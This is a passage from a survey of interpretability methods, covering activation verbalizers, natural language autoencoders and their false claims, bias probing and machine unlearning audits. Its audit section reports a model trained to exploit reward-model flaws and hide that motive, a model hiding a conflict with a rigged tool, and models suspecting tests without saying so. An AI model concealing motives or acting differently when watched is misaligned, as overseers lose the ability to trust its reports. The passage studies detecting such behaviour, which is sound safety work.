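A better test uses facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. For this, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of biographies of invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on it.

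In its first version, each person's attributes fit the stereotypes associated with their name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, although the verbalizer had never been trained on text about these people. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target, and accuracy fell to 3%. As with the green bananas, the prior now points to the wrong answer. When given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer produced answers that matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones.

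The third version used invented attributes as well as invented people. Both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target had learned them. The test was hard because the verbalizer had probably never seen some of the words it needed to produce. The attributes may also have been hard to find in the activations. In a larger version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

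The researchers next trained the verbalizer on the same invented facts as the target, and LIT's average accuracy rose to 0.24. LIT averaged 0.27 in their last experiment, in which the verbalizer had been trained on the facts but the target, an ordinary Llama 3, had not. The verbalizer was about as likely to give the right answer whether or not the target had been trained on the facts, so its answers were no evidence of what the target had learned.

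Li and colleagues studied only two methods, on models with about 8 billion parameters, and other verbalizers have done better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites results in which activation oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that did not appear in its conversations.

### Natural language autoencoders

LIT and activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, but few such questions exist about the things auditors most want to find out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method that needs no known answers. It trains one model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation and a second, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from the description alone.

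Both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, and a final linear step turns its last state into an estimate ĥ of the original activation h. Training minimises the average squared error,

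L = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

with every activation scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and training makes those with smaller errors more likely.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

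Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing this average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, they turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text and ask it to write what a language model would be thinking about at that point, then fine-tune the verbalizer and reconstructor on these summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the initial writing style helps keep the descriptions readable.

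Converting an activation to a description and back resembles InversionView's re-encoding check but is weaker, because training adapts the reconstructor to whatever the verbalizer writes, including its mistakes. InversionView re-encodes texts with the unchanged original model.

One advantage over activation oracles is that the verbalizer gets no question that could suggest an answer. When the researchers asked an oracle why an assistant had given a particular answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A disadvantage is that training takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an autoencoder can be reused on lightly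 fine-tuned versions of its target without retraining, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model they tried.

### Themes, details and repeated claims

The descriptions often contain confabulations, specific claims that the input text doesn't support. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract and check the claims that Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder made about input texts. About 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about finer details. Themes are easier to get right by luck, since a claim such as "formal historical writing" fits many texts.

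The researchers looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones without the original text. In one test, they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to be used to judge any single claim reliably.

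In another test, the verbalizer described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. This repetition is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources, though, because the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions and can repeat the same mistake in each, such as describing every banana as yellow.

Both tests cover only claims about the input text, which an auditor with access to that text can check directly. Claims about what the model intends or suspects are harder to check, and nobody knows whether they are accurate as often.

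### How other methods corroborated audit findings

Anthropic used the autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and treated the descriptions as hypotheses to test in other ways. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Anyone with access to the data can confirm this finding, whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

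In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a code-running tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, features for a number ending in 91 appeared before the tool call and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

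The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit". They changed this and related words to fit "mouse" instead, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, caution against overinterpreting such edits. In a similar experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the model's choice between odd and even numbers, which Anthropic's researchers interpreted as changing a belief. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model might instead have responded to the added vector as it would to a new instruction.

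Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is harder to corroborate because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Steering activations towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction.

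These experiments are good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and normal use. As Šekrst and Geld argue, the experiments don't establish that the difference is a belief about being tested. An activation that recorded only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark could produce the same results. The measure also missed cases on an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where it detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly.

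The last major test was an audit of a model with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents using the autoencoder could identify this motive without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

Li and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for this success. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the flaws, and its descriptions may have come from those weights. The descriptions would still be useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model had learned, but they wouldn't show that the activation contained the information. There is some evidence that it did, because descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer,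 presumably with the same starting weights, didn't mention reward models. A more direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and check whether its descriptions still mentioned reward models.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

In principle, a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could recover every activation perfectly even if the descriptions were always false. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "apple" for every banana and "banana" for every apple, the reconstructor would learn to reverse the swap.

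Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tried something similar with Qwen2.5-7B, in an experiment that Denamganaï also discusses. They trained one autoencoder normally and another from a warm start with deliberately false descriptions. After reinforcement learning, the second reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the first's 0.70. A language model judged only 0.7% of the second autoencoder's claims plausible given the text, up from 0.08% before reinforcement learning. In the normal autoencoder, the plausible share fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

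The false descriptions must have carried real information about the activations, because otherwise the data-processing inequality would have kept the FVE near zero. Some of that information was easy to see, since the false descriptions used for the warm start usually still quoted the end of the text correctly. The false claims also tended to stay close to the topic, and the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods went with which activations. A person reading the descriptions would have been misled about most of the rest. The experiment used one small model, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones, but it clearly shows that FVE can be high even when almost all the claims are false.

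Šekrst and Geld explain this by distinguishing between identifying a state and saying what it does. Their example is a description with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those words alone. If so, deleting the second claim would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording shifted the reconstructed vector.

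Denamganaï tested whether descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B get details right or only identify the right conversation, using activations from 40 conversations. A description won a comparison if its reconstruction was closer to the true activation than the alternative's. The right description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. This test resembles pairwise identification of brain scans, where recognising the general category is enough to win almost every time. The original description won only 60.2% of the time against a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and guessing would give 50%. This second test used 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval is 47% to 73%.

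Changing one claim in this way increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The score was therefore far more sensitive to wording than to the truth of a single claim.

A weakness of the 60% figure is that Denamganaï assumes the original description was true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims made by the released Qwen autoencoder. If "trademark" was wrong to begin with, even a reconstructor perfectly sensitive to truth would not be expected to do better with it than with "copyright".

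A test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) avoids this assumption. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder, one at a time, and checked whether each change made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Only about 2% did. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected only 28% of cases when checked on a topic the activation was known to contain. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be below 10%. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the general topic.

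In small models trained on synthetic stories, Dingeto also found private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer barely used this wording. Released autoencoders show less sign of such codes. When Denamganaï had another model rewrite the descriptions, the reconstructor could still reconstruct activations from them almost as well as before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating descriptions into French also reduced FVE only slightly.

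Even descriptions full of false claims can be useful. Lek and colleagues gave another language model only the descriptions and asked it to choose the true continuation of the text from ten options. For four released autoencoders, the model chose correctly at least 96% of the time, although more than three quarters of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. One text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave several wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis, but correctly indicated that the passage was giving someone's real name.

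Much of the descriptions' usefulness may come from summarising the input. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, losing roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Information that transfers between models is more likely to be about the text than about how one model processes it.

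### Rewarding more than the average activation

More training with the same objective doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that long training can also make autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks. Bazzani and Mossing developed extensions that reduce false claims and let the autoencoder use activations from several layers and positions.

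Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, because the usual one can ignore true and informative statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four and so provides one bit of information. But the reconstructor has to return a single vector, and the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. When activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the smallest possible expected error is

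2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. This is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise, as a diffusion model does with pictures. Suppose the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5). This is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1). The description now helps, so the verbalizer receives a higher reward for it. The full reward combines the errors at many noise levels.

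The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' own versions of the standard autoencoder. Accuracy measures how well another model could answer questions about features of the source text, such as its topic or language, using only the description.

| Target model | Method | Accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
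| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims on all three models without making the descriptions much less informative. Predictions of whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus. It isn't clear why false claims became less common, since the new reward still depends only on predicting the activation, and a false but distinctive claim can help with that. Most claims were still unsupported, so an auditor couldn't rely on any single one.

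### Training the target to be easier to read

Dingeto changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts about the text from the target's activations, and the target's weights adjust to make this easier. The target minimises

L = L_text + w L_facts,

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_facts is the classifiers' loss, and w sets how much the facts matter. This is called decodability supervision. It keeps the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. To avoid counting a private arrangement between the target and its classifiers, Dingeto measures success with new probes trained afterwards.

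In the synthetic stories, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. For Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, the chosen facts were which words had appeared in the recent text. About 44% of the words the verbalizer named had appeared there, compared with 6% for a version of the model without this training.

The new probes were more reliable than the verbalizer. Given a true claim and a false one, a probe ranked the true claim higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. Dingeto then edited true descriptions to include false words, choosing the words that harmed the reconstruction score least. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. Without the special training, accuracy fell from 82% to 51%, about the same as guessing. The probe has an advantage here because it reads the activation, which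 doesn't change when the description is edited.

Decodability supervision covers only the facts developers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. The training also has to continue, because the facts became hard to read again within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model may hardly use the facts it was trained to keep readable.

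The method therefore suits cases where developers want a model to keep certain information available for inspection. It can't reveal what an existing model retained, because it changes the model's activations. It would also be a poor way to check whether a hiring model ignores an applicant's sex, since choosing sex as one of the facts would train the model to retain it.

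## Information a model was meant to ignore or forget

A company may want its hiring model to ignore applicants' sex, or a regulator may order a company to make its model forget photographs the company had no right to use. An auditor can search the model's activations for the unwanted information, but finding it is often weak evidence that the model failed to ignore or forget it. A model that reads job titles picks up some information about sex from the titles alone, and a network trained without any pictures of aeroplanes can usually still tell aeroplanes from frogs. The auditor therefore has to work out how much the activations would reveal if the model had worked as intended.

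### Allowing for permitted information

Suppose a hiring model is allowed to use an applicant's occupation but not their sex. Half the applicants are nurses, 90% of them women, and half are engineers, 90% of them men. If an activation records only the occupation, the model has followed the rule, but a probe can still guess the applicant's sex from that activation with 90% accuracy, and a decoder can reconstruct the right sex just as often.

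What the auditor wants to know is the conditional mutual information,

I(A; h | P) = H(A | P) − H(A | P, h),

where A is the protected attribute, h is the activation and P is the permitted information. It measures how much the activation tells us about the attribute if we already know everything the model may use. In the example, our uncertainty about sex is 1 bit at the start and 0.47 bits once we know the occupation. The activation carries 0.53 bits about sex, but it adds nothing to the occupation, so the conditional information is zero.

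An audit that ignores the permitted information can also understate what a model retains. Suppose the activation records only whether the applicant's sex is the usual one for their occupation. Women make up half of the applicants for whom it is and half of those for whom it isn't, so a probe on this activation can only guess an applicant's sex. Anyone who also knows the occupation can work out the sex of every applicant, and the conditional information is 0.47 bits. A later layer that receives the occupation by another route could also compute it.

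The answer depends on what counts as permitted. If P is the whole CV, the conditional information is always zero, because activations computed from the CV can't add information to it. An auditor who chose that definition would clear a model that had learned to look for women's football teams. If P is too narrow, the auditor will fault the model for using legitimate evidence. Someone has to decide what P includes, on legal or ethical grounds, before anything is measured.

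To estimate the conditional information, an auditor can train one predictor of the attribute on P alone and another on P together with the activation, then compare their losses on new cases. The first predictor has to be good, because if it misses some of what P reveals, the second may recover this from the activation, and the estimate will overstate what the model retains beyond P. When P has only a few values, testing within each value is simpler. For example, the auditor can check whether a probe can distinguish women from men among the nurses alone.

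### Gender in ordinary photographs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained networks to name the objects in COCO dataset photographs that show people. They then trained a second network, the attacker, to predict the person's gender from the first network's output scores. Another attacker received only the correct object labels, which themselves reveal some information about gender, since photographs of plates show women more often than men. The researchers treated gender as binary because the available annotations did, and they tested the attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

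The attacker was right 67.7% of the time with the correct labels and 70.5% with the network's scores. The real difference is probably larger, because the network's mistakes should make its output less informative. When Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the network, the attacker's accuracy fell to 60.5%. The network's scores therefore raised the attacker's accuracy about 10 percentage points above what the network's task seemed to require.

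Balancing the training data did not stop the network from revealing gender. Wang and colleagues selected photographs so that each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. The correct labels then revealed almost nothing about gender (53%), but the attacker still reached 63% with the network's scores. With imSitu, a dataset of people doing various activities, the figures after balancing were 54% and 75%. The researchers suggest that the network relies on things nobody labelled. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, the network may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Because children appear more often with women, the network's score for cooking could then help reveal gender.

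One weakness is that the network's scores are continuous while the correct labels are only yes or no, so the attackers received different kinds of input. A score can reflect how large or clearly visible a plate is, which might be related to gender even in a network that works properly. Some of the 10 points may come from this. The experiment does show that gender-related information beyond what the labels contain reached the network's output, but not how often this changed the objects the network named.

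Wang and colleagues then trained the network against a critic. The critic was trained to predict gender from the last convolutional layer, and the network was trained to make this harder. The attacker's accuracy on COCO fell from 70.5% to 64.9%. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of objects it finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell by only 1.2 points out of 100. Painting a black box over every person reduced the attacker's accuracy about as much, to 64.0%, but lowered F1 by 12 points. Even with the people hidden, the attacker did much better than guessing, probably because of the objects around them.

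### Race in chest X-rays

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks were highly accurate on several kinds of scan, even when the researchers had heavily blurred or filtered the images. Body-mass index, breast density and diagnoses each predicted race much less well, so the most obvious medical explanations don't account for the result. Because these networks were trained to find race, their accuracy shows that the images contain information about it, but a network trained to detect pneumonia might discard that information.

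Glocker and colleagues (2023) studied networks of that second kind in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They kept the layers of a disease detector fixed and trained a new output layer to predict race, which amounts to a probe. They concluded that this test alone can't establish whether the detector uses race. The detectors' error rates differed between groups, but part of the difference disappeared when the researchers corrected for the groups' make-up and how common each disease was in them.

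Lotter (2024) found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects how networks recognise race. If machine settings count as permitted information, some of what a probe finds is harmless. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that disease detectors whose activations revealed more about demographics tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. This correlation across models gives an auditor a reason to investigate a particular model, but it doesn't show that the model uses race.

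### Why a clean reconstruction does not clear a model

Radiologists can't see a patient's race in a chest X-ray, so an auditor who inspected even a perfect reconstruction by eye would find no sign of it, although a network could predict it from the same image. Decoders can also lose an attribute that the activation retains, especially if the attribute affects only a few pixels.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this when they tried to make the removal of gender visible. They trained a network to black out parts of each photograph so that a critic couldn't tell the person's gender but the objects remained recognisable. The network removed faces, clothes or sometimes whole people. Yet on COCO, the attacker could still predict gender from the object network's scores 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the untouched photographs.

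The decoder may also learn to hide the attribute. In *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021) trained a classifier together with a decoder that turns the activations of every layer back into pictures. They wanted the classifier to recognise beards in photographs of celebrities while ignoring baldness. During training, they passed the decoded pictures to a separate, fixed classifier that detects baldness, and penalised the system whenever this second classifier's answer was not 50:50.

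The penalty made the beard classifier fairer. Its F1 score was 0.461 for bald people and 0.501 for everyone else, compared with 0.338 and 0.438 for an ordinary network. But Wu and colleagues worried that the decoder had only learned to draw pictures that got past the baldness detector, while the beard classifier still used baldness. This could happen because the penalty trains the decoder as well as the classifier. If the decoder gave everyone the same ambiguous hairline, the detector couldn't tell who was bald, even if the activations hadn't changed.

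To check, they froze the trained network and fitted a new linear classifier to its last hidden layer, without using the decoder. Its F1 score for baldness was 0.108, compared with 0.383 for the ordinary network and 0.371 for a decodable network trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the activations themselves. Some information about baldness may remain, though, because the check covered only one layer and only information that a linear classifier can read. Even a score of 0.108 may be better than guessing, since only about 2% of the people in this dataset are bald and calling everyone bald would give an F1 score of about 0.04.

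Removing the numbers that seem to hold an attribute is not enough either. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method that finds the 100 most revealing of the 512 numbers in a CLIP embedding and replaces them with neutral values. They then trained new linear probes on embeddings of face photographs. The last column of the table shows their own method, which removes ten directions, each a weighted combination of all 512 numbers.

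| Attribute | Guessing | Original embedding | 100 numbers replaced | Ten directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 59.3% |
| Race (7 groups) | 14.3% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 19.1% |
| Age (9 groups) | 11.1% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 29.6% |

Replacing 100 of the embedding's 512 numbers lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This makes sense if the attribute is spread over many numbers. Suppose each number carries an equally strong signal with independent noise. The signal-to-noise ratio of a probe that combines n of them grows with √n, so losing 100 reduces the ratio by only about 10% (√(412/512) ≈ 0.90). The measured drop in accuracy was smaller still, perhaps because many of the numbers carry overlapping information.

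### Forgotten classes that remain recoverable

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers often study it by making an image classifier forget a whole class, such as aeroplanes. They usually count this as a success if the classifier no longer labels any aeroplane correctly but still recognises the other classes.

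Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested the layers before the final one by freezing them and training a new final layer on all the classes, including the forgotten one. This is again a linear probe. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The table shows accuracy on the single forgotten class for some of their networks.

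| Network | Own output, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% |

The random-label method continues training with wrong labels on the pictures to be forgotten, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that seem most relevant to those pictures. SCRUB pushes the network's answers on these pictures away from the original network's answers, and NegGrad+ runs training in reverse on them. All four methods reduced the network's own accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, but after random labels or SalUn, a new final layer recognised the class almost as well as the original network had. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also reports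 that several methods that reduce accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero leave the class easy for a linear probe to recover.

Gao and colleagues explain how the final layer can produce this result by itself. This layer stores a list of weights for each class and predicts the class whose weights best match the activation. In a thoroughly trained classifier, the weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average activation. With three classes, these averages might be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), equally spaced around a circle. An aeroplane whose activation is (1, 0) then scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the other two.

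If only the aeroplane weights are reversed, to (−1, 0), the aeroplane picture scores −1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other two, so the network will never label it an aeroplane. Pictures from the other two classes score 1 for their own class and 0.5 for aeroplane, so the network still labels them correctly. The activations haven't changed. Gao and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, reversed training on a class leads to weights of this kind. They also ran the unlearning methods on the final layer alone, and in most cases this erased the class from the output about as well as changing the whole network did.

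### What a retrained network shows

However, the retrained network in the last row of the table had never seen a picture from the forgotten class, and a probe on its activations still recognised 77% of that class's pictures on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 score is higher than the scores for the original network and every unlearned network in the table. A network learns general features such as edges, wings and sky from the other classes, and these also help to separate aeroplanes from everything else.

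Recovering a class from activations therefore doesn't by itself show that the network remembers its training pictures. An auditor gives the network new pictures of aeroplanes, and its activations contain information about those. Unlearning should remove the old pictures' influence on the weights, so the relevant comparison is with a network that was never trained on them, much as Meehan and colleagues used a reference encoder to detect memorised photographs. By that standard, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that random labels and SalUn left an excess of about 15 percentage points. SCRUB and NegGrad+ left none that this probe could find.

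Gao and colleagues nevertheless treat a lower probe score as better, even when it falls below the retrained network's. They propose tying the final layer's weights to the class averages, so that a method can't succeed by changing only those weights. Combined with one unlearning method, UNSIR, this reduced the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31%. They say that their versions consistently score below the retrained network, but their results include exceptions. With random labels, the probe reached 86% on CIFAR-10, and the network itself still recognised 81% of the class. It is also unclear why a deletion request would require a score far below the retrained network's, since a network that is unusually bad at representing aeroplanes has lost more than the influence of the deleted pictures.

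The size of the excess depends heavily on the test. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe with a test that needs only five labelled pictures of the forgotten class. The five-picture test averages the activations for those pictures and counts another picture as a member of the class if its activations are close enough to the average. The researchers repeated both tests for ten classes and three training runs on each dataset, and also ran the five-picture test on an untrained network with random weights.

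| Network | Five pictures, CIFAR-10 | Five pictures, CIFAR-100 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |
| Only early layers changed | 92.1% | 59.0% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| Random weights | 25.5% | 22.4% | not reported | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn's excess over retraining is 52 percentage points in the five-picture test but 6 with the probe. On CIFAR-100, there is no excess in the five-picture test but 5 points with the probe. The retrained network does little better in the five-picture test than one with random weights. The random network's score gives an idea of how much comes from the pictures themselves, since pictures of aeroplanes, for example, tend to have a blue background.

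For the second row, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block of layers and the final layer, and unlearned the class by changing only the earlier layers. The network's own accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, the five-picture test recovered much more than it did after SalUn, although the probe scores were almost identical. So a method can match the retrained network in one test by moving the class's activations without making the class any harder to separate from the others.

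Labelled examples raise a further problem because they might teach the network the class again. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid this by using no real pictures to recover the class. They pass random activations to the network's final layer. Activations classified with high confidence keep their labels, and those with the lowest confidence get the label of the forgotten class. They then retrain the final layer on these examples, using real pictures only to test it afterwards.

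Even this worked on the retrained networks, which had never seen the class. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy rose from 0% to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class. For networks unlearned with a method called Bad Teacher, it rose to between 77% and 99.8%. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained network's score from the unlearned network's score for the same class. They say that even high recovery is not evidence of anything left over from the forgotten class if the retrained network recovers just as much. For each method, they report the class with the largest excess. This suits a worst-case audit, but the largest of ten noisy differences will usually be above zero even if the method leaves nothing behind. A small excess, such as the 0.18 (on a scale up to 1) for simple fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, is therefore weak evidence that the network retains anything of the class.

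### Decoding pictures from unlearned networks

Few published audits seem to reconstruct pictures from an unlearned network's activations. Feng, Tu and colleagues (2026) report one in *FG-OrIU*. They took unlearned networks' activations for pictures from forgotten classes and searched for pictures that produce matching activations, using the same untrained-network prior as Onoo and colleagues. For four existing unlearning methods, the search returned blurred but recognisable copies. Over three pictures, the copies' structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was between 0.34 and 0.75, compared with about 0.94 before unlearning. After Feng and colleagues' own method, which pushes the activations of forgotten classes away from the directions they used to occupy, SSIM was 0.01 or 0.02.

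Feng and colleagues conclude that the older methods forget only superficially. The reconstructions show that the last layer's activations retain a good deal of the picture, and the prior can't have supplied the particular faces or objects because it had never been trained on any. But the network had just been given the picture as input, so a network that had never seen the class might allow an equally good reconstruction. Feng and colleagues didn't include a retrained network or one with random weights in the comparison. They did train a network from scratch for their accuracy tests, but gave it no more training than the unlearning methods received. It would have been a poor control, because in one face-recognition test it identified only 9% of the people it was supposed to know, compared with 74% for the original network.

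The near-zero similarity after their own method is also hard to interpret. The activations may no longer contain the picture, or the search may have failed because the method made the activations unusual. Reporting the remaining gap between the activations would help distinguish these cases.

Other studies reconstruct forgotten material without starting from the activation of a particular image. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* searches for inputs that a classifier assigns to each class after unlearning.

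According to this 2026 paper, the classifier is much less confident about the inputs found for a forgotten class than about those for other classes, so an attacker can tell which class the company deleted. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tests image generators that should no longer be able to draw a concept such as churches. It searches for starting noise from which the generator reproduces a given picture of the concept, and finds many different starting points that work. But the paper also reports that such a generator can reproduce a church picture cut into small squares and shuffled, so its success with the intact picture may partly reflect how flexible it is. Some attacks instead compare a model before and after unlearning, but they don't read activations. For example, *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) reconstructs deleted pictures from differences in gradients.

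An auditor with access to a model from both before and after unlearning can also compare its activations. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, do this to catch companies that only pretend to have made a model forget data, for instance by changing its final layer. They check whether activations changed more for the forgotten data than for similar data the model was allowed to keep. A large change does not prove deletion, since rotating every activation would change the numbers without losing any information. Partly for this reason, they also check whether each picture still has the same neighbours, which a rotation would preserve.

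### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

None of these tests shows whether a model uses what its activations retain. Amnesic probing tests for use by removing a property and checking whether the predictions change. Elazar and colleagues, who developed it for language models, removed the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This trains a linear classifier to predict the property, takes the direction w that the classifier relies on, and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

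h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

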